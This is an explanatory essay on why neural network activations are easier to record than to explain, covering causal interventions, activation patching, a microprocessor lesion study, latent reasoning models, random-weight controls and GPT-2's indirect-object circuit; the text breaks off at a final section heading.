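# Why a neural network's activity is easier to record than to explain

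## What a recording shows and what an explanation must add

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a very large number of simple calculations. Its units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight (a number that stays fixed after training), adds the products and passes the total through a simple function. The result is the unit's activation, which the next layer takes as input. For example, suppose a unit has weights 2 and −1 and uses a common function that turns negative totals into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. If it receives 3 and 4, the total is 2 and so is the activation. If it receives 1 and 4, the total is −2 and the activation is 0.

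Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They convert each token into a long list of numbers, transform those lists layer by layer, and end with a score for every token that could come next. An automatic training procedure sets the model's weights. It repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error in its output, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error. People therefore specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the trained weights as implementing algorithms that transform the activations step by step into an output. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what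 those algorithms are.

A neural network is easier to record than a brain because it runs on a computer, where researchers can copy every activation from memory without disturbing the calculation. Running the same weights on the same input again will produce the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. But the recording is only a table of numbers, with no indication of which ones mattered. A model with 50 layers and 5,000 activations per layer produces 250,000 of these numbers for each token it processes. Sharkey and colleagues say that someone understands how a network reaches its decisions when knowledge of the mechanism lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or do something else useful, such as control it. A table of past activations, however complete, does not meet this practical standard.

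### Three questions about one activation

Suppose a unit in the middle of a language model has a high activation whenever the text is in French. Someone who asks why could want to know which tokens produced the high value, and through which earlier units and weights. Perhaps the unit responds to accented letters, or to a few very common words. The person could also want to know how later steps use the value. It might raise the scores of French words as the next token, or it might have no effect on the output. Or the person could want to know why training led to such a unit, which is a question about the training data and how the weights changed.

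Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A researcher can establish that a unit responds to French without knowing whether the model's handling of French depends on it. Sharkey and colleagues therefore treat the causes of a component's activation and its downstream effects as separate problems, and Barez and colleagues devote a separate chapter to the dynamics of learning. The cases that follow mostly concern where activations come from and what later steps do with them, and only occasionally the history of training.

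### Two units with the same recording

Even in a network with only two internal units, a perfect recording can fail to show which unit the output uses. In one such network, the input x is either 0 or 1, and units h1 and h2 both copy it. The output y copies h1, so y = 1 × h1 + 0 × h2.

| Run | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 1, with h1 set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
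| x = 1, with h2 set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The top two rows contain everything that recording can yield. The columns for h1 and h2 are identical, and both match the output. Researchers often analyse recordings with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property from the activations. A probe for x succeeds every time on h1, on h2, and on their average. More recordings would only repeat the same two rows.

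The bottom two rows come from an experiment that overwrites one unit during the run and lets the rest of the calculation proceed. Setting h1 to 0 changes the output, but setting h2 to 0 does not. The experiment works because it leaves one unit at 0 and the other at 1, a combination that never occurs when the network runs undisturbed.

In this example, the weights alone show that h2 doesn't affect the output, because the output multiplies it by 0. But in a language model, one activation typically feeds thousands of units in later layers. Some amplify its effect while others cancel it, and the size of each contribution depends on the rest of the text, so no single weight determines what the activation does to the output. Overwriting the activation and rerunning the remaining layers measures the combined effect of all these paths.

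### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies this scheme to interpretability, and its running example is refusal, in which a chatbot declines a harmful request.

At the level of association, a researcher only observes. They collect prompts, note which ones the model refused, record the activations at some layer, and check whether those activations predict refusal, that is, whether p(refusal | activations) differs from p(refusal). If it does, refusal is decodable from the layer. This does not establish that the layer computes refusal, or that the model uses the information there. An earlier layer could carry some other concept that influences both the recorded activations and the refusal, making the two correlated without either causing the other.

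Probes have run into this problem. Joshi and colleagues describe a linear probe that identified parts of speech with more than 97% accuracy from the activations of BERT, a Google language model. Many readers concluded that BERT works with nouns and verbs internally. John Hewitt and Percy Liang then found in 2019 that probes of similar capacity also do well on random labels with no linguistic content, so a good part of a probe's success can come from what the probe itself memorises. Yanai Elazar and colleagues reported in 2021 that how easily a probe extracts a property is a poor guide to how much the model's performance depends on it.

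The bottom two rows of the table are at the level of intervention. The researcher sets the activations to a value they choose, written do(h := h̃) in Pearl's notation, and compares how often the model refuses with and without the change. A difference shows that changing this layer changes refusal under the conditions of the test. It does not show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, because other parts of the model may be able to produce the same effect. It also does not guarantee the same result on new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals.

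A counterfactual concerns one particular case, such as whether a model that complied with a specific jailbreak would have refused if its activations had been different. Joshi and colleagues hold that evidence from one level never justifies a claim at the next, and that counterfactuals need a structural model, meaning an explicit account of which variables there are, how each depends on the others, and what stays fixed when one changes.

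How hard that requirement is to meet depends on the counterfactual. In Joshi and colleagues' example, a model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and outputs "Paris", and someone asks what it would have output if layer 5 had held the activations that "The Colosseum is in" produces. Pearl's method for answering such questions has three steps: infer the unrecorded circumstances that shaped the actual case, make the change, and compute the result with those circumstances held fixed. Joshi and colleagues object that the usual experiments carry out only the second step. The first step is hard for a patient who took a drug and recovered, because nobody knows everything about the patient or can run last week again. A network with fixed weights leaves much less to infer. Its weights and input determine the scores it gives to every possible next token, and the researcher can also fix the random draw by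 which a chatbot picks among likely tokens. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) accordingly treats the network's own computation as a complete causal graph. Rerunning the same input with a specified edit therefore answers a counterfactual exactly, but only for that input and that edit.

People usually care about broader counterfactuals, such as "Had the model not taken this sentence for a question, it would have replied differently," which names no activation. To test this, a researcher has to decide which activations amount to taking a sentence for a question, what values they would otherwise have had, and what should stay the same, such as the question mark or the polite tone that often goes with asking. Different decisions lead to different edits, which can produce different outputs. Even in the two-unit network, "Had the network not detected that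 x was 1" could mean setting h1, h2 or both to 0, which would give outputs of 0, 1 and 0 respectively. Any test of such a claim also tests how the researcher translated the concept into activations, so if the predicted change doesn't appear, it can be hard to tell whether the claim or the translation was wrong. Joshi and colleagues describe a related obstacle, which is that examples where sentiment and topic always change together cannot yield a variable for sentiment alone.

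Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how often papers claim more than their evidence supports. They rated 185 claims from 50 interpretability papers twice, once for the level that the method reaches and once for the level that the language implies. The language ranked higher in 53.5% of cases. Usually the excess was one level, but in 12.4% it was two, typically where researchers had trained a probe and then written that the model "encodes" a property. These figures are uncertain. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the main ratings, and when seven models rated the same claims, their agreement on the level of the language was only 0.56, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The rule book also counted "encodes" and "represents" as counterfactual claims, although many researchers use these verbs loosely for "is decodable from". Excluding the most conventional phrasings lowered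 the share to 47.0%. Joshi and colleagues add that the count concerns language and gives no reason to think the underlying findings are wrong. It is still a good reason to check what the experimenters did in any paper of this kind, rather than rely on the verb.

### Measuring the effect of an edit

Mueller and colleagues give a general formula for the effect of an internal component. Let m be some measure of the output on input x, z the component's activation, z₁ its natural value and z₂ the value that the researcher puts in its place. The indirect effect is

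$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(z = z_2)).$$

With x = 1 in the small network, setting h1 to 0 has an effect of 1 − 0 = 1, and setting h2 to 0 has an effect of 1 − 1 = 0.

Experiments differ mainly in where z₂ comes from. In an ablation, the researcher removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. The choice can change the result. When x = 0, setting h1 to zero has no effect because h1 is already zero, and this could be misread as evidence that the output doesn't depend on h1. Setting h1 to its average of 0.5 changes the output on both inputs, but h1 never takes that value when the network runs normally. In a large network, an unnatural value can disrupt later layers in ways that have little to do with the component's usual function.

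Activation patching takes the replacement from a run on another input, so that the value is at least one the network does produce. The researcher picks two prompts that differ in the respect of interest, a clean one and a corrupted one. Let the clean prompt be the one about the Eiffel Tower and the corrupted prompt the one about the Colosseum, and let the measure be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". Suppose this difference is 3.0 on the clean prompt and −1.0 on the corrupted one. The researcher now runs the Colosseum prompt again, overwrites one component with the activations it had on the Eiffel Tower prompt, and gets 2.0. To make such results comparable, researchers express them as a share of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

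$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{2.0 - (-1.0)}{3.0 - (-1.0)} = \frac{3.0}{4.0} = 0.75$$

A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. The score can fall below 0 if the patch pushes the output the wrong way, or rise above 1 if it overshoots.

The 0.75 depends on the measure. Models convert their scores into probabilities with an exponential rule. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only candidates, the probability of "Paris" would be about 0.95 in the clean run, 0.27 in the corrupted run and 0.88 in the patched run. Measured by probability, the same experiment would give about 0.9. The 0.75 is also not the component's share of the total effect, because a second component, patched by itself, could score 0.75 too. A network can also have backup routes that hide a component's importance when someone removes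 it. Patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether the component is enough to restore the answer, while patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the answer depends on it. Joshi and colleagues, following advice from Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda, recommend doing both, but they regard even the pair as only a step towards proving a component necessary.

Researchers must first decide what to edit. Single units are often a poor choice because many of them are polysemantic, Sharkey and colleagues' term for units that respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Researchers therefore often work with features. The word has several uses in the literature, and here it means a direction or unit in the activations that someone takes to stand for one property. A direction is a fixed mixture of units, such as "0.6 of this one plus 0.8 of that one".

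One proposed reason for the mixed responses of single units, or neurons, is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so features must share them. Two neurons can hold three features if the features are directions in the plane 120 degrees apart. Reading one feature then also picks up each of the others at minus half its strength, which does little harm as long as the three rarely occur together. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers credit with a particular task. Calling something a circuit is therefore a causal claim, which needs interventions to support it.

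### A chip with nothing hidden

The easiest way to judge whether complete access leads to an explanation is to study a machine that people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. An earlier project had photographed the chip through a microscope and reconstructed the wiring of its 3,510 transistors, the tiny switches that make up such chips. A simulator could therefore run the chip and log the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, at about 1.5 gigabytes per second. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

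A good analysis of a processor should come close to the explanation in any textbook. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, and the decoded signals switch on the parts that carry it out. These parts include registers, which hold one byte each, and an arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

The recordings were full of patterns. Jonas and Kording counted each switch of a transistor from off to on as a "spike", like the firing of a nerve cell, and found a few transistors whose spike rate followed the brightness of the most recent pixel on the screen. In a brain, such a transistor would look like a cell for brightness. But they knew from the chip's design that none of the five transistors they displayed was directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness, and they suspected the match came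 from differences between stages of the game. Activity averaged over regions of the chip also showed rhythms much like those of brain tissue, but the chip's rhythms were by-products of the computation.

Some results were correct. When the activity of all the transistors was compressed into six components and compared with 25 signals of known purpose, some components matched the two phases of the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Another method infers that one region influences a second if the first region's past activity helps predict the second's. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that holds results of arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. A reader who had all of the findings would still not know that the chip fetches and decodes instructions, or that it contains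 an adder.

Then they intervened. One at a time, they forced each transistor permanently on, which they treated as the equivalent of destroying a nerve cell, and checked whether the game still got as far as drawing its first frame. For 1,565 transistors it made no difference to any game. For 1,560 it stopped all three. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped exactly one. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

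The 186 transistors carry out simple functions, such as a step in an addition, and have no special connection with any game. Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that there are Donkey Kong transistors. It can be true, as a statement about an intervention, that forcing a particular transistor on stops Donkey Kong and leaves the other two games running. The mistake is to infer from this what the transistor is for, and more such experiments on the same three games would not have prevented it.

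The study has limits as evidence about methods in general. Whether a game draws its first frame is a crude measure, and a transistor stuck on is rather different from a missing one. The simulations covered only the start-up of each game. Jonas and Kording tested what they call the naive use of standard techniques, and they warn against generalising freely from processors to brains. The same caution applies to neural networks. They say it would have helped to control the exact code running during each lesion, so that they could isolate a single operation. A better theory would also have helped, since someone who knows that processors contain adders can search for one. Researchers who study neural networks can choose any input, which often lets them isolate an operation, but they seldom know beforehand which parts to search for, because no engineer designed the parts.

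## Latent reasoning models and patterns that appear without the supposed mechanism

Language models often do better on problems with several steps if they write the steps out before they answer, a practice known as chain of thought. Writing takes time, because the model produces one token after another, and it forces every intermediate result into words. A latent reasoning model skips the writing. At the end of the prompt it takes the list of numbers that its last layer has computed, called the hidden state, and feeds it back in at the place where the next written token would go. After a fixed number of rounds it returns to ordinary text and gives its answer. In symbols,

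$$h_t = F(x, e_1, \dots, e_t), \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t),$$

where x is the prompt, F the network, h the hidden state and e the input made from it. The function g either leaves the hidden state unchanged or applies a small learned transformation. Researchers call each h a latent thought, a name that presumes rather a lot.

People can read a model's written reasoning, though it can misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Latent thoughts are available only as recorded activity, so researchers have searched the recordings for something that resembles reasoning. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) re-examined what others had found in two latent reasoning models, Coconut and CODI.

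Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced Coconut, which they train in stages. It starts on problems with fully written solutions, and each later stage replaces more of the written steps with latent thoughts. Zhenyi Shen and colleagues train CODI by self-distillation. One network learns to solve each problem both in writing and through latent thoughts, and training brings its activations when it uses latent thoughts closer to those when it writes out the steps.

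Hao and colleagues interpreted Coconut's thoughts as a breadth-first search, which checks everything one link away, then everything two links away, instead of following one path to its end. Suppose a puzzle states that Rex is a dax, that every dax is a wug and a fep, and that wugs and feps belong to further categories, then asks which of two distant categories Rex belongs to. Starting from dax, a breadth-first search would check wug and fep first, then the categories they belong to. Coconut's early thoughts seemed to keep several categories open at once, and its later thoughts seemed to settle on those that led to the target.

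Shen and colleagues proposed that CODI uses its latent thoughts as a scratchpad for intermediate values. If someone has three boxes of four pens and gives away five pens, the model would store 12 in one thought and use it to reach 7. Their evidence was largely that numbers like the 12 appeared under the logit lens, a method that puts a hidden state through the model's final output step, as if the model were about to write a token, and reads off the result.

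### The same patterns without the mechanism

Each reading attributes a pattern to how the model works or was trained, so the pattern should be weaker in a model without that mechanism or training. To test this, Aswal and colleagues trained several models from GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million weights. They trained each model separately on graph puzzles like the one about Rex, with 500 test problems, and on grade-school arithmetic word problems, with 1,319 test problems.

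One control, which Aswal and colleagues call pause-as-thought, has the same thought positions and training stages as Coconut, but a fixed learned vector fills each position, so no hidden state is fed back into the model. Another control keeps Coconut's feedback but disrupts the curriculum by drawing 30% of the training updates from a stage other than the current one. The remaining two controls had no latent training. One is base GPT-2, with no training on either task, and the other is a GPT-2 trained on ordinary written solutions. Aswal and colleagues forced thought positions on these two to see what the same analysis would find.

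To look for the search, they ran each model for some number of latent thoughts, made it begin a sentence with "Every", and measured how likely it was to continue with each category at the corresponding distance from the start. They scored the spread of probability over these candidates from 0 (all on one) to 1 (perfectly even). Coconut behaved as Hao and colleagues had described. Its spread fell from 0.47 after one thought to 0.14 after four, when its top candidate was correct in 92.9% of the puzzles. In the pause model, which has no feedback, the spread fell from 0.51 to 0.13 and the top candidate was correct in 97.3%. In the altered-curriculum model, which has the feedback, the top candidate instead became less accurate, falling from 90.7% of puzzles correct after one thought to 70.9% after four.

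If Coconut holds several paths open at once, it must also give some probability to candidates that don't lead to the target. Aswal and colleagues found that nearly all the probability it gave to candidates went to those that lead to it.

This is strong evidence that feedback does not explain the pattern, but weaker evidence against search in general. The pause model solves 95.4% of the puzzles, and it could be finding the path by running its own search from layer to layer.

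For the scratchpad, Aswal and colleagues counted how often an intermediate result from the reference solution appeared in the logit lens output. The table shows this percentage at successive thought positions.

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | 75.1 | 0.5 | 73.0 | 0.4 | 70.8 | 0.5 | 70.1 |
| Coconut | 29.4 | 73.0 | 19.7 | 71.6 | 30.4 | 64.8 | 29.2 |
| GPT-2 trained on written solutions | 51.6 | 7.1 | 40.6 | 10.3 | 39.4 | 12.1 | 36.2 |
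| Pause model | 65.4 | 65.6 | 64.3 | 62.2 | 60.0 | 58.9 | 58.6 |
| Base GPT-2 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

CODI, Coconut and the GPT-2 trained on written solutions all alternate, even though that GPT-2 had never had a latent thought position before the test. So although CODI's row looks as if the model stores a result, computes, and stores the next one, the alternation alone doesn't show that it works this way. The pause model doesn't alternate. Its overall hit rate is higher than CODI's (62.1% against 41.5%), but it solves far fewer of the problems (26.4% against 41.8%), so what makes the sums readable isn't what makes a model good at arithmetic.

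Aswal and colleagues also tested whether the results appear in order, with the first thought matching the first written step and so on. CODI matched in 63.9% of cases at position 0, 15.3% at position 2 and 3.2% at position 4, which they take as evidence against an ordered scratchpad. But a model that stores results only at every other position could score poorly on this test even if its results were in order, because its second result would be at position 2, where the test counts only the third as a match.

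### Removing and replacing the thoughts

A model can skip its latent thoughts and answer directly, so it is easy to test whether it needs them. The table shows the percentage of problems that each GPT-2 model solved with and without its latent thoughts.

| Model | Graph, with | Graph, without | Arithmetic, with | Arithmetic, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, altered curriculum | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
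| Pause model | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |

Without its latent thoughts, Coconut solved one fewer of the 500 graph puzzles, so the pattern that looked like a search was in states the model didn't need for them. The thoughts clearly mattered on arithmetic, where Coconut solved 391 problems only with them and 21 only without them.

Unlike the others, the altered-curriculum model did better at arithmetic without its latent thoughts. Aswal and colleagues say that this behaviour needs further checks. The model may have kept getting early-stage examples, which include written steps, until the end of its training, and so may fall back on writing when the latent thoughts are missing. Its score of 39.1% is close to the 41.9% of the GPT-2 trained on written solutions. If this guess is right, Coconut's drop to 7.7% partly reflects an unfamiliar format and overstates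 how much of the arithmetic happens in the latent thoughts.

A model that can answer without its latent thoughts may still use them when they are present, if it has another way to reach the answer. Aswal and colleagues therefore used activation patching. They chose another problem with a different answer as the corrupted prompt, and patched one layer at a time at either a single position, all the latent thoughts together, or the whole prompt.

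Their measure compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, and not only the scores of two answers. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows when the second gives little weight to tokens that are likely in the first. They average it over the tokens of the answer, leaving out fixed phrases such as "The answer is:", and compute

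$$\mathrm{IE} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\text{clean} \,\|\, \text{patched})}{\mathrm{KL}(\text{clean} \,\|\, \text{corrupted})}.$$

As in the Eiffel Tower example, 1 means full restoration and 0 means none.

The scale gives high scores to partial recovery. Suppose two possible answers have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in the clean run, 0.1 and 0.9 in the corrupted run, and 0.5 each after the patch. The divergences are 0.37 for the patched run and 1.76 for the corrupted one, so the score is 0.79, although the patch has only made the two answers equally likely. The same patch would score 0.5 if the scale measured the share of the probability gap it closed.

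On the graph puzzles, restoring all of Coconut's thoughts had almost no effect. The average divergences reported for that experiment give a score of about 0.07, compared with 0.90 for restoring the prompt. On arithmetic, restoring the thoughts had the larger effect, scoring about 0.69 compared with 0.52 for the prompt. Restoring a single thought scored between 0.07 and 0.40, so no single thought accounted for the whole effect.

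To find the directions in the thoughts that most affect the model's error, Aswal and colleagues then computed how that error would change on each problem if each number in a thought shifted slightly. They kept the few directions that account for 95% of this sensitivity. For Coconut on arithmetic, they kept about 127 directions, out of the 768 dimensions of a GPT-2 small hidden state. Deleting those directions cut Coconut's accuracy from 35.7% to 9.2%, while deleting the same number of random directions left it at 34.6%.

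On the graph puzzles, about 12 directions were enough, and deleting them changed nothing. But multiplying them by 100 flipped 34.4% of Coconut's answers, against 1.2% for random directions. Aswal and colleagues conclude that influence is graded, so asking whether a model "uses" its thoughts or bypasses them is the wrong question. The arithmetic results and the differences between tasks support this well. The multiplication result is weaker support because the network never reaches such states by itself. At 25 times the normal strength, only 2.4% of the answers flipped, and CODI's answers on the puzzles hardly changed at any strength. The result shows that these directions can disturb an answer, but not that they normally help to produce it.

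### A model ten times larger

Aswal and colleagues repeated the experiments on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a Meta model with 1.24 billion weights. The pause model again reproduced the search pattern without feedback. All the models with trained thought positions now solved at least 99.6% of the graph puzzles, and removing the thoughts made no difference. On arithmetic, removing the thoughts lowered Coconut's accuracy from 33.2% to 12.1% and CODI's from 44.6% to 23.5%. The altered-curriculum model, which had improved without its thoughts in the earlier experiments, fell from 51.7% to 49.4%.

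CODI's alternation also did not appear in the larger model, where the hit rate peaks at positions 0, 3 and 6 with no regular switching between neighbours. Nor did the models with more readable intermediate results always solve more problems. The logit lens found intermediate results in 72.5% of Coconut's thought positions, compared with 30.7% for base Llama and only 9.0% for the altered-curriculum model. Yet the altered-curriculum model solved the most problems of all the latent models, while base Llama solved 7.7%.

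The extension to Llama also complicates the paper's own account. Restoring all of Coconut's thoughts on arithmetic scored only about 0.20, although removing them lowered performance by 21 percentage points. In GPT-2, thoughts with little influence barely changed from one step to the next, while influential ones changed more. This division was less clear in Llama. Aswal and colleagues list the small models, the maximum of six latent steps and the separate training for each task among the study's limitations. The argument against inferring a mechanism from a pattern holds up better across the two models than any positive description of what latent thoughts do.

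### Networks that have learned nothing

The pause model is a control for one claim about one kind of model. A cruder control, which works for any network, is to repeat the analysis on the same architecture with random weights.

The argument for this control draws on a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond. A scan covers many small volumes, and the analysis tested each one separately without correcting for the false alarms that so many tests produce by chance. At an error rate of 5%, 10,000 tests on pure noise yield about 500 false alarms.

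In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) ran 300 sentences from IMDb, a film website, through a BERT with random weights and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with whether the sentence was positive or negative. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not been fitted to.

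The network had not been trained to detect sentiment, but its input contained words that express it. Even with random weights, each word produces its own pattern of activations, so a sentence with "awful" in it has a different average activation from one with "superb". The probe then learns from the labels which pattern goes with which verdict. This makes the comparison with the salmon rather loose. Correcting for the number of tests removes the salmon's apparent emotional response, but it would not remove the information that words carry into the activations. Méloux and colleagues also attribute the deeper problem to the same recording being compatible with many explanations, rather than to a missed correction.

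Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope this undoes superposition, so that each dictionary entry stands for one feature, such as French text or legal language. They check by reading the passages in which an entry is active. Thomas Heap and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders score similarly on random and trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The text is again a likely reason, because any given word is absent from most passages, and even a random network turns it into a fairly consistent pattern that the dictionary can pick out. An entry that is active on legal language may therefore reflect only the vocabulary of contracts, rather than anything the model has learned.

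Méloux and colleagues propose using the random network as a null hypothesis, the explanation researchers must rule out before accepting a finding. Suppose a probe reads sentiment from a trained network with 85% accuracy. The researcher makes 100 copies with different random weights, fits a new probe to each, and gets accuracies between 62% and 71%. If training made no difference, the trained network would outperform all 100 copies only about once in a hundred times. The gain from training is at least 14 points over the copies, rather than the full 35 points over a coin toss. When Méloux and colleagues applied a formal test of this kind to probes, some findings disappeared and the effects shrank substantially.

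They nonetheless call correcting such errors "a very low bar". Beating a random network shows that training made a difference, but training changes nearly everything about a network, so this doesn't show that the proposed mechanism is responsible. For example, base GPT-2 has trained weights, but it is about as weak a control for CODI as a random network, with an overall hit rate of 0.4% against CODI's 41.5%. If Aswal and colleagues had stopped at that comparison, the evidence for the scratchpad would have looked strong. Its weakness became apparent only when they used controls trained on the same problems. Interventions, like probes, need controls, since some causal tests also find explanations in random networks.

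### What recordings are good for

Observation is still useful. The search and the scratchpad were worth testing because someone had first noticed a pattern in the hidden states. Observation also takes less compute than intervention, because one recording of each prompt is enough to fit probes at every layer, whereas interventions need a new run for each layer, direction and strength.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, recommend probing first for this reason, and their results show how far the advice can be trusted. They studied models trained on both images and text, and wanted to know whether these models draw on visual representations when a problem contains only text. For each model they took the average activations for text and for images and used the difference between them as a direction v. They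 then removed that direction from the activations during text-only problems:

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha\,(h \cdot v)\,v,$$

where α = 1 removes it completely. One set of problems described a walk in words and asked whether it ended where it began. A comparison set asked for the value of logical expressions.

In Chameleon-7B, a Meta model, removing the direction at layer 5 lowered performance on the walks by 27.6 percentage points and raised it on the logic problems by 5.6. A probe given only the activations' position along the same direction could tell the two kinds of problem apart perfectly at that layer, so someone who had started with the probe would have looked in the right part of the network. But the probe scored near its best across roughly the first half of the layers, so it couldn't single out layer 5, and in the early layers it was at most about one standard deviation better than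 probes on random directions. It also detected only which task a prompt belonged to, which can largely be inferred from the vocabulary.

BAGEL, a ByteDance model, has separate pathways for understanding and generating images. In the understanding pathway, the probe reached 72.9% at layer 27, well above random directions, but removing the direction did not particularly harm the walks. Removing 16 directions at once harmed the control tasks more (32.3 points) than the spatial ones (19.7). In Qwen3-VL-8B, from Alibaba, the mismatch was reversed. The direction with the strong causal effect separated the two kinds of problem only 54.0% of the time, while random directions averaged 82.5%, so using the probe to choose a direction would have ruled out the right one.

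For some purposes, the causal question doesn't matter. A barometer is useful to a sailor because it predicts storms, even though it doesn't cause them. Similarly, a probe that reliably flags a certain kind of input is useful even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects, as long as new inputs resemble those used to fit the probe.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Emu3, another model trained on images and text. On walks that ended away from the starting point, a probe could tell whether the end lay ahead or behind with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 67% for always giving the more common answer. Emu3 itself answered only 12–18% of the questions about the walks correctly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model represents the information but fails to access it or turn it into an answer. But the probe worked best at the very first layer, before the model had done much with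 the text, so it may be picking up cues in the wording rather than a position that the model has worked out. Running the probe on a copy of Emu3 with random weights would be a good way to check.

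## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 and what interventions can miss

The sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end in "Mary". John is the subject of the last clause and Mary is its indirect object, the person who receives something. Such sentences can be completed with a simple rule, which is to find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. The model scored the indirect object above the subject in 99.3% of them. The average gap between the two scores was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

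Answers that agree with the rule don't show that the model applies it. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for the parts of the network that produce the gap, and attributed most of it to 26 attention heads. Other researchers have since tested this circuit in many ways, so it is a good example for learning what interventions can miss.

### How attention heads move information

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by a block of ordinary units called an MLP. Every token has its own running list of 768 numbers, called the residual stream, which each head and MLP reads from and adds its result to. An MLP works on one token at a time, so only attention heads can carry information from one token to another.

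A head computes a query from the current token's list and a key from the list of each token so far. The better a token's key matches the query, the more attention that token receives. The head then computes a value from each token's list, averages the values, weighted by attention, and adds the result to the current token's list. So queries and keys determine which tokens a head reads from, and values determine what it copies. The table shows what each of the seven classes of head does in the sentence about John and Mary.

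| Class of head | Active at | Reads mainly from | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | the word after the first "John" | the first "John" | a record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | the second "John" | the first "John" | the position of the first "John" |
| Induction | the second "John" | the word after the first "John" | the position of the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | the final "to" | the second "John" | a signal to avoid "John" and its position |
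| Name mover | the final "to" | "Mary" | "Mary", which raises its score |
| Negative name mover | the final "to" | "Mary" | the reverse, which lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | the final "to" | varies | "Mary", after the removal of the name movers |

The S in S-inhibition stands for "subject". These heads change the queries of the name movers, which then attend to Mary rather than John. The circuit also contains heads that work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that training produces them because they make the model less confident, which reduces the penalty when it is wrong.

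### Tracing the circuit backwards

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working back from the network's output with a method they call path patching. Ordinary activation patching, as in the Eiffel Tower example, replaces a head's output for every later part of the network, so it can't separate the head's direct effect from its effect through other heads. Path patching replaces the output only for selected later parts.

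The researcher first runs the model on a second sentence from the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to", where neither of the first two names is the obvious answer. They save one head's output from this run. Then they run the model on the original sentence, but send the saved output to the receivers only, along routes that pass through no other head. The receivers and everything after them run as usual. If the score gap drops, the head was supplying those receivers with something the answer depends on.

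Wang and colleagues first made the output scores the receiver. Replacing heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 greatly reduced the gap, while replacing 10.7 or 11.10 widened it. (The first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from 0.) They then made the queries of the first three heads the receivers and found that four heads in layers 7 and 8 mattered. When they repeated the step with the values of those four heads as the receivers, they found the duplicate token and induction heads.

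Path patching locates connections, but calling a head a "name mover" is a claim about its function that requires separate evidence. To test this claim, Wang and colleagues calculated what each of these heads would output if it attended only to a single name. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

They also tested whether the duplicate token and induction heads pass on the repeated name or only its position. Patching in these heads' outputs from sentences with altered position information reduced the score gap by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they used sentences with a different repeated name in the same position, the reduction was less than 8% as large. These heads therefore pass on mostly the name's position and very little about the name itself.

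### Three tests of the circuit

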